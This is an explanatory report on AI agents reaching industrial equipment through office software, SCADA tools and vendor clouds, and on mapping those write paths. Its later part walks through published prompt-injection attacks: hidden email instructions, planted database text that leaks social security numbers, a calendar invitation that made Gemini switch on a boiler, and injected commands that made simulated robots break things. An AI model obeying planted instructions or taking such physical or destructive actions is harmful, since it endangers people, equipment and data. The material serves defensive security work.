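# Security gaps where AI agents and business software connect to physical operational technology

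## How plants are controlled and what an AI agent adds

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as heating tanks, running conveyors, pumping drinking water and unlocking doors for people with the right badge. Early OT ran on isolated networks with specialised hardware, while email, purchasing and production planning ran on ordinary office computers, or information technology (IT). The two have become connected because managers want live production data and engineers want remote access. Companies have recently begun adding AI agents, software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools with limited human intervention. An agent may work entirely in office software and still change what a machine does, usually through several intermediate systems. The security gaps lie along that path, and finding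 them takes some knowledge of both office software and OT.

### One temperature loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of control as a loop of sensor, controller and actuator. For example, a tank of liquid resin that must stay at 60 °C might be heated by steam running through a jacket around it. A thermometer sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, or target value, of 60 °C and calculates how far to open the steam valve. The valve moves, the resin warms, and the next reading starts the cycle again. A cycle takes milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process, and no person takes part in it.

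PLCs commonly do this arithmetic with a formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

valve signal = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the reading. The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants to suit the equipment. Suppose Kp is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, and ignore the other two terms. A reading of 57 °C, 3 degrees below the setpoint, then opens the valve by 15 points. If somebody raises the setpoint to 80 °C, the error jumps to 23 degrees, the formula gives 115 points, and the valve opens fully. The formula includes no check on whether 80 °C is a sensible target for the liquid in the tank.

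Whoever sets the setpoint controls the process. An operator can enter it at a human-machine interface, a screen that also shows readings and alarms. When loops are nested, one loop calculates the setpoint for another. The setpoint can also come from SCADA, the supervisory software that operators use to monitor and command many controllers. A SCADA server polls its controllers at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends them new setpoints when required. Within a single site, a distributed control system often does the same job. The plant's data store, called the historian, keeps the readings for engineers and planners to study.

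Hazardous processes usually also have a safety instrumented system, a separate control system with its own sensors, logic and valves. It is used only to bring the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. On the resin tank, it might shut off the steam at 95 °C, whatever the PLC is doing. The analysis of physical consequences covers how far a plant can rely on that separation.

### Levels, zones and conduits

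Engineers commonly sort a plant's equipment with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery at Level 0 to the company's business networks at Levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, nine government agencies, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, used the model to show where plants use AI or could use it.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC list |
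|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Thermometer, steam valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screen, SCADA | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian; manufacturing execution system, which turns production orders into work on particular lines | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
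| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, purchasing, planning | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of exported plant data |

A buffer network, or demilitarized zone, sits between the office and the plant, usually between Levels 4 and 3. Traffic from either side stops there, so an office computer never connects directly to the plant. A planner who wants last week's temperatures might read them from a copy of the historian in the buffer. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a Level 4 machine cannot communicate directly with anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. Some plants go further and install a unidirectional gateway, which passes data in only one direction. NIST issued a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) in January to begin revising its guide, so the details may change.

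The IEC 62443 standards for industrial security divide a plant into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security needs, rather than into hierarchical levels. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines a conduit as a "logical grouping of communication channels" that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. The tank's PLC and operator screen might form one zone, the safety instrumented system a second and the planning software a third. The standards require the plant's owner to assess the risk of each zone and conduit and to set a target security level for it.

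Both schemes control the links between machines, but a permitted link can carry a harmful value as easily as a harmless one. An ordinary production order leaves the planning software at Level 4, crosses the buffer to the manufacturing execution system at Level 3, becomes a recipe in SCADA at Level 2 and arrives as a setpoint in the PLC at Level 1. Each step connects neighbouring levels, as the rule requires. Companies built such chains deliberately to turn customers' orders into products. An agent that can edit the order therefore has some influence over a valve the PLC controls, even though the agent is near the top of the Purdue diagram and the valve is at the bottom.

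### What an agent is made of

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, breaks an agent into parts. In an agent that handles customers' orders, a large language model interprets each message and picks the next action. Tools are the operations the agent can perform, such as looking up stock or amending an order. Memory holds notes from earlier steps and jobs. Credentials, which are secret keys or tokens, let the agent log in to other services, and companies often store them in a connector, a saved link to one service. Triggers are the conditions that start the agent, such as the arrival of an email, so it can act without being asked. Some agents also create other agents to do part of a task.

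An AI model acts on the outside world through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for the company's Claude models. A developer first gives the model a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and the arguments. Software outside the model, usually the customer's own application, reads the request, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as text. The application repeats this cycle until the model stops requesting tools. Because ordinary program code carries out every request, a plant can add a check there before a request takes effect.

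Many applications now make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by other systems. The release notes for the July 28 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) give an example: a request of the type "tools/call" for a tool named "search", with the single argument "otters". A call that changed a temperature would have the same form, with a different tool name and a number as its argument. Each request also carries the name and version of the application that sent it. An investigator can use these to identify the program that made the call, but not the email or person that prompted it.

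The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it leaves the implementation to application developers. A plant that wants a human check has to confirm that its own software includes one.

SCADA vendors have begun to build the connection into their products. In September 2025, Inductive Automation, which makes the SCADA platform Ignition, announced an MCP module that would give AI systems access to Ignition's tag data, databases and configuration management (Inductive Automation, 2025). A tag is a named value in a SCADA system, such as a tank's temperature or its setpoint. Customers could also write their own tools in Python. A first version followed in February 2026, and Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early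 Access* notice describes it as a limited release for connecting OT data with outside language models. Neither announcement shows that any plant lets an agent change a setpoint this way, but the engineer who writes a custom tool decides whether that tool allows it.

### How agents differ from older automation

Plants have automated decisions for decades. CISA and ASD's ACSC count even ladder logic, the traditional rule-based way to program PLCs, as AI in the broad sense. A ladder-logic rule might close the steam valve whenever the resin passes 70 °C. The rule works the same way every time, and an engineer can read and test it.

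Predictive models came later. One trained on the historian's records might estimate that the steam valve has an 80% chance of sticking within a month. Such estimates can be wrong, and they can become less accurate as the plant changes, but the model only displays them on a screen. A person still has to decide what to do about them.

An agent given that same estimate might check the stores for a spare valve, order one, and move next Tuesday's production to another line so that a fitter can do the job. Each step may be sensible, but nobody wrote the sequence down beforehand, so nobody tested it. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the agent may act differently when given the same input again. The input also includes free text from outside the company, so an attacker can try to steer the agent by hiding instructions in a message. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that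 language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

AI agents in plants mostly monitor equipment and send notifications so far, and few have much autonomy, according to two practitioners at an industrial engineering firm (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026, *Agentic AI in OT*). In their typical case, an agent finds that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run, not the time since its last service, and recommends a new maintenance schedule for a person to approve. The paper gives no count of plants. It also reports that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from the organisation. A company's list of official AI projects would miss that use.

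### Three teams, three kinds of protection

IT security staff learn to protect data and accounts, so they check who logged in, with what permission, and whether information leaked or changed. According to NIST, their usual priorities are confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order. When an office computer behaves oddly, they can disconnect, restart or patch it the same evening.

OT engineers protect continuous production, and managing their equipment like office systems could damage the plant. They often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and their equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office systems. NIST puts safety first in OT, then availability, with confidentiality last.

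Functional safety engineers protect people and equipment from hazards in the process itself. They start with a physical event, such as an overheated tank, and work out what could cause it and what would stop it. AI developers use the word "safety" much more broadly, but in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC it always means physical safety, and "security" means protecting information and information systems.

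Now suppose the resin plant makes two grades. Grade A stays at 60 °C and slowly hardens if it gets much hotter, while grade B needs 80 °C. A customer emails to change a future order from A to B. The order-handling agent misreads the message and instead changes the batch already in the tank. The planning software looks up the recipe for grade B, and the new setpoint travels down to the PLC.

The IT team's logs show the agent's own account using a valid token to amend an order, which is a routine task for it. ASD's ACSC describes a similar effect in a scenario about a hijacked purchasing agent, where the attacker's actions run under a trusted identity and the audit logs look legitimate. The control room operators see a setpoint that came from the usual source and is within the tank's normal range, because grade B runs there most weeks. The loop holds the tank at 80 °C. The safety engineers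 have nothing to investigate either, because the temperature is well under the 95 °C limit and nobody has altered any equipment. By morning the resin has begun to set in the tank and the pipes.

The route from the agent to the steam valve is a write path, meaning any chain of connections through which an agent's output can change the state of physical equipment. The chain can include people. If the agent had only emailed its advice to a planner, who then typed in the change, the route would still be a write path.

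A write path, or a failure on one, is a blind spot if no single team can see it and is also responsible for it. In the resin plant, the operators could see 80 °C on their screen, but questioning recipes was not their job. The planners were responsible for the recipe but could not see what was in the tank.

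## Tracing every path from an agent to equipment

The resin plant's agent reached the steam valve through planning software, a manufacturing execution system, SCADA and a PLC, and each team knew only its own part of that chain. To find such chains in advance, a company needs to inventory connections as well as machines. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* covers the machines. Under its process, a plant sets the scope, identifies its assets, collects their attributes, sorts them into a taxonomy and keeps the record up to date. But an agent's reach depends on how those assets connect to each other, to office software and to people.

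### Working from both ends

At the office end, an analyst takes one agent and lists its tools and connectors, the accounts behind them, and everything those accounts can change. The list includes access the agent's job doesn't require, because an agent chooses its own actions and can choose badly. For each item, the analyst identifies which systems or people act on it. For instance, an agent that can edit the maintenance calendar can influence the fitter who reads it, and the fitter can shut down a pump. The analyst follows each chain until it reaches equipment or ends.

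Starting at the plant end, an engineer picks one actuator, such as a steam valve, and works backwards. A PLC drives the valve. The operator screen, an engineer's laptop and the valve maker's remote-maintenance service might each be able to change the PLC's setpoint, program or operating mode. The engineer then asks what can change the instructions those three send, and continues until each path reaches an agent or a person who decides without an agent's advice.

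A company needs to trace paths both forwards from its agents and backwards from its equipment. Tracing forwards misses agents that nobody has declared, such as the tools that engineers try out on their own, but tracing backwards still leads to the engineer's laptop. Tracing backwards tends to stop at the edge of the plant network, because OT engineers seldom see what feeds a vendor's cloud service. The IT team can check whether the company's own software sends data to that service.

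The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends that IT and OT staff build the record of OT systems together. It advises them to start with the systems whose failure would matter most, then look at outside connections, particularly any that can change a component's configuration or control the process directly.

Some attackers already trace these paths backward. The industrial security firm Dragos found several state-aligned groups mapping control loops in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026). The groups identified engineering workstations and copied configuration and alarm files, which helped them learn where commands start and how they travel. An intruder may therefore know of a write path that the plant has never documented.

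The plant's own drawing will have gaps. Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large infrastructure operators, and most could not see every asset on their OT networks, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). The operators ran an average of seven separate security tools. When nobody knows whether a link can write, it is sensible to record that it can until someone has checked.

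### Agents with tools for SCADA and PLCs

The shortest write path is a tool that lets an agent write directly to SCADA or a PLC. In an example from Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, a user types "Stop motor 3". A software layer between the AI application and the plant converts the message into controller addresses and sends it over an industrial protocol such as Modbus TCP. The MCP layer is likely to add 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the hardware loop has to stay under 10, so an agent is too slow to replace the PLC in the loop. It can still change the setpoint, which doesn't require that speed. According to the article, written by a controls engineer, AI cannot reach the machine without this middle layer, and the PLC can check incoming values. But someone has to program those checks, and a middle layer that offers a stop command will pass it on.

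Ignition's official MCP module comes without any tools, so it can write only if the customer's engineers add a write tool. AI applications log in with an API key. A configuration file lists the tools each server offers, either by name or with an asterisk, which offers every tool in a project. Inductive Automation describes the asterisk as useful for testing. If a plant leaves the asterisk in place, an engineer who later adds a write tool to the project also gives it to the agents already using that server, without opening the configuration file.

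Inductive Automation plans to release its own tools but wants to define guardrails first, according to the podcast Manufacturing Hub. In its survey of people who downloaded the module, the top use, at about 80%, was help with project development, such as writing scripts and building operator screens. An engineer may later put the agent's script into service, so this use also creates a write path to equipment, though a slower one.

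Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server*, an independent open-source server for the same SCADA platform, has 17 tools, most of which only read data. One of the others writes a value to a tag, and another runs any Python script on the gateway, the central server of an Ignition system. Both stay off unless someone starts the program with "--enable-writes" and the address of a live gateway, which also needs matching web endpoints. Nodeblue warns that the two tools can actuate real equipment and describes their writes as unaudited; it also sells a product with built-in approval and auditing. An inventory should include the version number, because Nodeblue introduced live writing in version 0.3 but didn't list the off-by-default setting until version 0.5.

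The server for WinCC OA, a SCADA product from the Siemens subsidiary ETM, is easier to leave open to writes. ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server* includes a sample request to set a pump's setpoint to 50%. The TOOLS setting lists what the agent may use, and customers who want a read-only server have to leave the write tools off that list. The sample configuration for version 1.2.0 includes dp_set, which writes values. Versions 1.2.0 and 1.3.1 also each give a sample list labelled read-only. In version 1.3.1, that list includes the tool for managing connections over OPC UA, an industrial data protocol, although the same page tells customers to exclude that tool if they want to prevent writes.

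An add-on for a code editor can install the WinCC OA server and set it to start automatically. Glama's *WinCC OA MCP Server* lists a default configuration that lets the agent create and write values. In that configuration, the server accepts connections on every network interface of its computer, though a client still needs the right token.

ETM professional control also supplies written instructions for particular industries. Its *Oil & Gas Industry Instructions* tell the model to treat emergency shutdown systems as read-only and to keep pressure at or below 100 bar. A model might not follow these instructions, and the write path exists as long as dp_set is on the list.

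Tenable OT Security monitors plant networks and does not control equipment. *Tenable OT Security MCP Server* (aqamahn, 2026) describes an unofficial server for this product with 59 read tools and 71 write tools. The agent cannot see the write tools until an administrator sets an environment variable, which the program reads at startup. Every write is only a preview by default, destructive changes need a second confirmation, and the server refuses any write it cannot log.

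Aqamahn's tools can hide an asset or switch off a detection policy, which makes other write paths harder to see, but none of them moves a valve or starts a network scan. The read tools can help with the inventory. One lists an asset's communication paths, and another flags disabled subnets, which the monitoring system does not watch.

The same product can be read-only in one plant and have write access in another, so the inventory entry should be based on the configuration of the running copy.

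### Paths through services, sessions and people

Other write paths contain no industrial tool. A workflow platform can use a login stored in a connector to call the web interface of an equipment vendor or a building-management system. An agent that can start such a workflow might then change the temperature of a cold store without its own connection to the plant network.

Attacks on supermarkets in October and November 2026 showed the power of such interfaces, though there is no sign that an AI agent took part. *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how attackers remotely took over Danfoss refrigeration controls, reportedly at hundreds of French stores, and staff arrived to find freezers warming the food. Retailers and maintenance firms use such controllers to adjust settings without visiting each shop, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s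 Supermarkets*. Investigators have not published the exact method.

Attacks on grocery refrigerators affected 23 stores in the Swedish chain ICA. A spokesperson said in TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* that an external provider had supplied the stores' control systems, and that all the stores had connected the equipment outside ICA's centrally managed network. An inventory that began with ICA's central IT systems could easily have missed those connections, but tracing back from the freezers would have found them.

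An agent on an engineer's laptop can gain access to OT without a formal AI project. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* explains that the agent works inside the engineer's authenticated session and inherits the engineer's access to SCADA dashboards, maintenance systems and remote portals. In one hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes large files that look unused. Some of them are production records on a shared plant drive, which is open through a remote session. If the deleted files had included current recipes, a production line could have stopped. For each account that can change OT, the inventory therefore needs to list the devices where its user logs in and the AI software on those devices.

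People can also complete a write path by following an agent's advice. In a second example from Manufacturing Business Technology, a technician loses her connection to an engineering system after a software update. She undoes the update on an agent's recommendation, which restores the connection but also brings back a serious security flaw that the update had fixed. A work order can similarly lead to a change in equipment if an agent writes "replace the pressure valve with type B" and a fitter carries it out.

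Industrial Cyber's *SME Questionnaire Form*, a request for expert comment on AI in OT security, identifies AI's influence on engineers and operators as the immediate concern, ahead of autonomous control. A person on the path can stop a bad instruction only if they have the information and time to question it. The analyst should ask what each person would see that might make them refuse. They may see very little. For example, plants often approve field changes by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice, as Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) notes, and AI tools can now clone voices.

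An agent can also edit data that another system acts on later, as the resin plant's agent did with a production order. Freezers are a simpler example. They run scheduled defrost cycles to melt the ice on their coils, so an agent that can edit the schedule can warm the food without sending a command to the freezer. After the October attacks, France's cybersecurity agency advised operators to inspect defrost schedules as well as temperature settings, according to Outlook India.

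Paths through data are easy to miss because the agent and the controller may never communicate directly. For example, an agent might write to a database on Monday that a controller reads on Thursday. To find these paths, an engineer has to list the files, tables and calendars that each control system reads, and then everyone and everything that can edit them.

### A reactor with four approved links

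A fictional company makes an adhesive in a batch reactor, a closed, stirred vessel holding 5,000 kg of liquid. Steam in a jacket heats the liquid to 70 °C, and the recipe allows 65 to 75 °C. With the steam valve fully open, the liquid warms by about 1 °C a minute. The reaction also gives off heat, and above about 110 °C it produces heat faster than the cooling water can remove it. A safety instrumented system shuts off the steam and fully opens the cooling at 90 °C. The reactor's controller accepts any setpoint from 20 to 120 °C, because the company also uses the vessel for other products.

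The company's AI agent reads suppliers' emails and plans production. If a supplier reports a late delivery or a weaker batch of raw material, the agent revises the plan on a workflow platform. The platform copies each plan to a cloud service run by the vendor of the reactor's heating unit. Every plan has a field for the batch temperature, and the vendor's software loads that temperature into the reactor's controller as the new setpoint. Four departments each approved one of the four links, and each had a good reason.

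| Link | Who approved it, and why | What can pass along it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier email → agent | Purchasing, so that news of deliveries reaches the plan | Any text from a supplier, or from someone posing as one |
| Agent → workflow platform | IT, so that the agent can update plans | Dates, quantities and batch temperatures |
| Workflow platform → vendor's cloud | Maintenance, so that the vendor can schedule servicing between batches | The whole plan, including the temperature |
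| Vendor's cloud → reactor controller | OT engineering, so that the vendor can tune the heating remotely | Temperature setpoints |

Nobody approved a connection between the agent and the reactor's heating, but the last three links together create one. A supplier's email can influence the temperature through all four links. The same problem arises in real installations, which typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor. Help Net Security reported that SANS found no single party documents whether the combination can send commands into control systems.

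The company can find the path by drawing its systems as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow runs from X to Y if something in X can change what Y does or contains:

supplier email → agent → workflow platform → vendor's cloud → reactor controller

The full drawing has a few more arrows. The workflow platform sends orders to the purchasing system. Operators can enter setpoints at their screen, using recipes that a process engineer has signed and the agent cannot edit, so an arrow runs from the screen to the controller. The agent reads past temperatures from a copy of the historian, and that arrow points to the agent because the information flows that way.

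A reachability search starts at the agent, follows every outgoing arrow, then does the same from each point it reaches. It skips points it has already visited, so it cannot loop forever.

| Arrows followed from the agent | Newly reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | Workflow platform |
| 2 | Purchasing system, vendor's cloud |
| 3 | Reactor controller |
| 4 | Historian copy |

The controller is on the list, so there is a possible write path. If the search also records how it first reached each point, it can print the whole chain. Traced back from the controller, the chain goes to the vendor's cloud and the operator screen, then the workflow platform, then the agent, and finally the supplier's email and the historian copy. The search examines each link at most once, so a laptop can handle thousands of links in moments, though compiling an accurate list of those links takes far longer.

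The search assumes that every link passes on whatever it receives, so an engineer has to check each path it finds by following a value along it to see whether the value arrives. In this plant, a temperature that the agent enters reaches the controller unchanged. If the vendor's software ignored the temperature field, the agent could affect only the timing of batches, or perhaps nothing. The search will also miss a real path if one of its links is missing from the data.

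Removing any one of the last three links would disconnect the agent from the reactor, but some of the links are more useful than others. The agent needs its link to the workflow platform to plan production. Cutting the link from the vendor's cloud to the controller would stop the vendor from tuning the heating remotely, though it would also make the reactor safer from an intruder in the vendor's systems. The link from the workflow platform to the vendor's cloud is the easiest to give up, because Maintenance wanted it only for sharing dates and can send those to the vendor's service desk instead. Blocking suppliers' emails would leave the write path in place, so the agent could still enter a wrong temperature by mistake.

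After cutting a link, the company should run the search again. Without the link to the vendor's cloud, the search reaches only the workflow platform and the purchasing system. If the agent also emailed temperatures to the operators, who typed them in, the search would still reach the controller by that route.

The company might keep the link, because a weaker batch of raw material needs a slightly warmer reactor and the process engineers like having the plan adjust the temperature. The company then has to limit what can pass along that write path.

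### What to record for each link

Four facts about each link make the graph useful after the first search: its direction, the identity it uses, its owner and the date of its last review. The entry for the link between the workflow platform and the vendor's cloud might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction | Workflow platform to vendor's cloud; the vendor's software acts on what it receives |
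| Identity | One account at the vendor, shared by all the company's workflows |
| Owner | Maintenance manager |
| Last review | March 2025 |

The direction should reflect what the link permits, because people often describe a connection by its usual purpose. Maintenance would probably say this one "shares the schedule", which is true but leaves out the temperature. The identity shows whose name will appear in the logs. Here the vendor sees the same account whether a planner or the agent changed the plan, so its logs don't show which of them did.

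The owner is a named person who can answer questions about the link and have it switched off. For any new OT connection, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends a business case that names a senior risk owner. The business case should also cover the purpose and benefit of the connection, the acceptable risk, the effects of a compromise, and whether the plant would depend on outside services that make it harder to isolate during an incident.

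Review dates can reveal a problem that no single entry shows. Suppose the company connected the agent in June 2026. Maintenance had reviewed the link to the vendor's cloud 15 months earlier, when only human planners entered temperatures. Nobody has altered that link since, but it now carries some data supplied by an agent. A simple query can find such cases by listing every link that was last reviewed before a new connection was added upstream of it.

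### How many companies have mapped their paths

Rough survey figures suggest that few companies have done this work. Help Net Security reports that 37% of organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to OT had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents were unsure whether this was possible.

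If the operational deployments all belong to the 37%, the 26% means that at most 0.37 × 0.26, or about 10%, of all organisations have confirmed write access, and fewer once pilots are excluded. The question also covered AI in general, including optimisation models that are not agents. Help Net Security gives no sample size for this survey. The 696 practitioners in its *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) answered a separate SANS survey that year. The AI survey had commercial backing. The event page for its results, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), names a sponsor and lists a marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT as co-presenter.

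Only 11.9% of respondents to a survey by the analyst firm Takepoint Research had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect physical equipment, safety systems or continued operation, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Nozomi and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored the survey alongside the trade publication Industrial Cyber.

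The questionnaire, Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), was an anonymous web form on which the company name was optional. The respondents therefore chose to take part, and several could have worked for the same company. Nozomi Networks does not state how many people responded. Some may have had few agent paths to map, since only 5.0% reported an AI agent in production for OT security.

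## Testing whether outside messages can steer the agent

Once a company has traced a write path from an agent to its equipment, it needs to know who can influence the agent. An outsider can influence it by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a specific target.

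### Why a model may follow instructions in its data

A PLC keeps its program separate from its readings, so an abnormal temperature reading can cause a bad calculation but cannot change the program. A language model lacks this separation. The application around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls into one sequence of text, and the model generates its output from all of it. The application labels each part with its source, and developers train models to give some sources more authority than others. But this training only makes a model tend to follow the more authoritative sources, and a well-worded message can overcome that tendency.

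Agent software can also label messages with the wrong source. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, injection through group chat succeeded against all the models. The agent software labelled every group member's message as coming from the user, while it labelled tool output as tool results. A plant can check its own software for this mistake without running an attack.

An agent that follows planted instructions is a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. A supplier has no account on the workflow platform, but the agent does, so the platform receives a valid request from a permitted account. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) showed the same effect in a database with working access controls. The attacker could not read the private table, so they planted instructions in a public one. When an authorised user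 asked an ordinary question, a database agent read the planted text, fetched employees' social security numbers with that user's access, and prompted a second agent to email them out.

### Where outside text gets in

For each agent on a write path, the analyst lists everything it reads and who can put words there.

| What the agent reads | Who can put words there |
|---|---|
| Supplier email and attachments | Anyone with the address, including someone using a supplier's stolen account |
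| Calendar entries | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts automatically |
| Maintenance and support tickets | Staff, contractors, and customers if a web form creates tickets |
| Equipment manuals | The manufacturer, and anyone who can replace the file |
| Alarm and tag descriptions | Engineers, integrators and vendors who configure SCADA |
| Another agent's output | Anyone who can influence what that agent reads |

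Naik and colleagues hid their instructions in a text field for a department's name. A tag description is a similar place, though people seldom think of it as a message. Such a field stays in the system, so an agent may read it many times, whereas it might process an email only once. Naik and colleagues point out that an attack that works on only one query in 500 could still leak data within five days at a company of 100 people.

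Passing text through another agent doesn't make it safe. In the main set-up, which used Claude Sonnet 4 in every role, the attack never succeeded. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, took over the database role and Sonnet 4 remained the coordinator, the attack worked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instructions, so the coordinator could no longer recognise them as suspicious. These are 2025 models, but the result is a good reason to test the whole chain of agents together.

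Email was one of the harder routes for attackers in *LivePI*, with success rates between 2% and 20% depending on the model. Links to code repositories worked in all four attempts against four of the five models. A plant that tests only email could therefore miss its weakest input.

### The calendar invitation that switched on a boiler

Researchers have already used prompt injection to operate physical devices through a commercial product. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using their own accounts and a home with connected appliances. An attacker needed only the victim's email address and the ability to send an email or invitation, or to share a document.

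To target the home appliances, the researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The victim later asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, passed the question to a calendar agent, which returned the event titles. Google allowed only the orchestrator to start other agents and kept each agent's working context private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's answer, which included the planted title.

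The planted text also delayed the action by making Gemini wait for an everyday reply from the user. When the user thanked the assistant, the orchestrator called the home agent, which in separate runs switched on the boiler, opened the windows and turned on the lights. A safeguard that checks only the step in which an agent reads outside text would miss an attack like this, because the action comes later and appears to follow from something the user typed.

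The paper covers 14 scenarios in five classes and rates the risk of each.

| Class | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Steering the current conversation | Offensive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Altering long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the same agent's tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Starting another agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
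| Opening apps on the phone | Streaming video of the user (critical), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

Nassi and colleagues describe all 14 threats as demonstrated, but they argued from their other results that phishing and the worm would work, and they took disinformation from earlier work. They also state that 73% of the threats were high to critical, although the figure from their list is 10 out of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the video attack twice, since their table lists two products for it. That would give 11 out of 15, or 73%.

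The ratings combine impact with likelihood. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The appliance attacks scored 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for the knowledge required, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's involvement, for an average of 2.5, or "very likely". The windows scored higher than the boiler on impact because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the resident. A factory would need its own impact scores, since running a home boiler for a few extra hours mostly wastes money.

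The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. According to Google's statement on the Nassi, Cohen and Yair project website, the company extended user confirmations to sensitive operations, including device control. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google said the defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations, but its statement includes no success rates.

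The researchers estimated that a wider set of defences would reduce the likelihood of the attack to "unlikely" and keep every risk at medium or below. They assumed that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised computers and months of preparation. Their new scores average 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". If preparation took weeks instead, the score for preparation time would rise from 0 to 1 and the average to 1.33. The attack would then be "moderately likely", and the risk from the windows would return to high. Automated attack tools have improved since 2025, so the assumption of months now looks weak.

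### Injected text in a team of robots

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied how injection spreads when several machines share a planner. They ran 252 simulations of household robots in a kitchen, mostly five for each condition, using GPT-4o-mini in a system with no filters. The robots had an ordinary job, such as putting bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, while the planted text contained a harmful instruction, such as breaking a mug and an egg or putting a knife in the microwave.

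The researchers planted the text either in the task or in what a robot observed, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. With a bare command, the robot completed 50% of the harmful actions when the text was in the task and 20% when it was in an observation, so the model made some distinction between instructions and data. With three kinds of more persuasive wording, including a false safety notice, the gap shrank to 10 percentage points or less.

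In 80 runs with a single robot, the robot achieved the harmful goal but left its real job unfinished in 55%. It completed neither in 25%, resisted and finished its job in 7.5%, and did both in 12.5%. The runs where it did both are the hardest to notice, because a supervisor who checks only whether the job is done would find nothing wrong.

With two robots, the planner sent both robots' observations to the model in a single request. Text planted in the first robot's observations led the second robot to act harmfully in all five runs, but text planted in the second robot's never affected the first. The model wrote the robots' actions in order, and Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that planted text can affect only the robots that come later in the prompt. They recommend putting the agents that read untrusted text last.

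These results come from a simulated kitchen with an older, small model, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a factory. The route the messages took is more relevant, because several production agents might share one planner or one set of notes, and a message to one agent could then affect equipment that another controls.

### Measured rates for 2026 models

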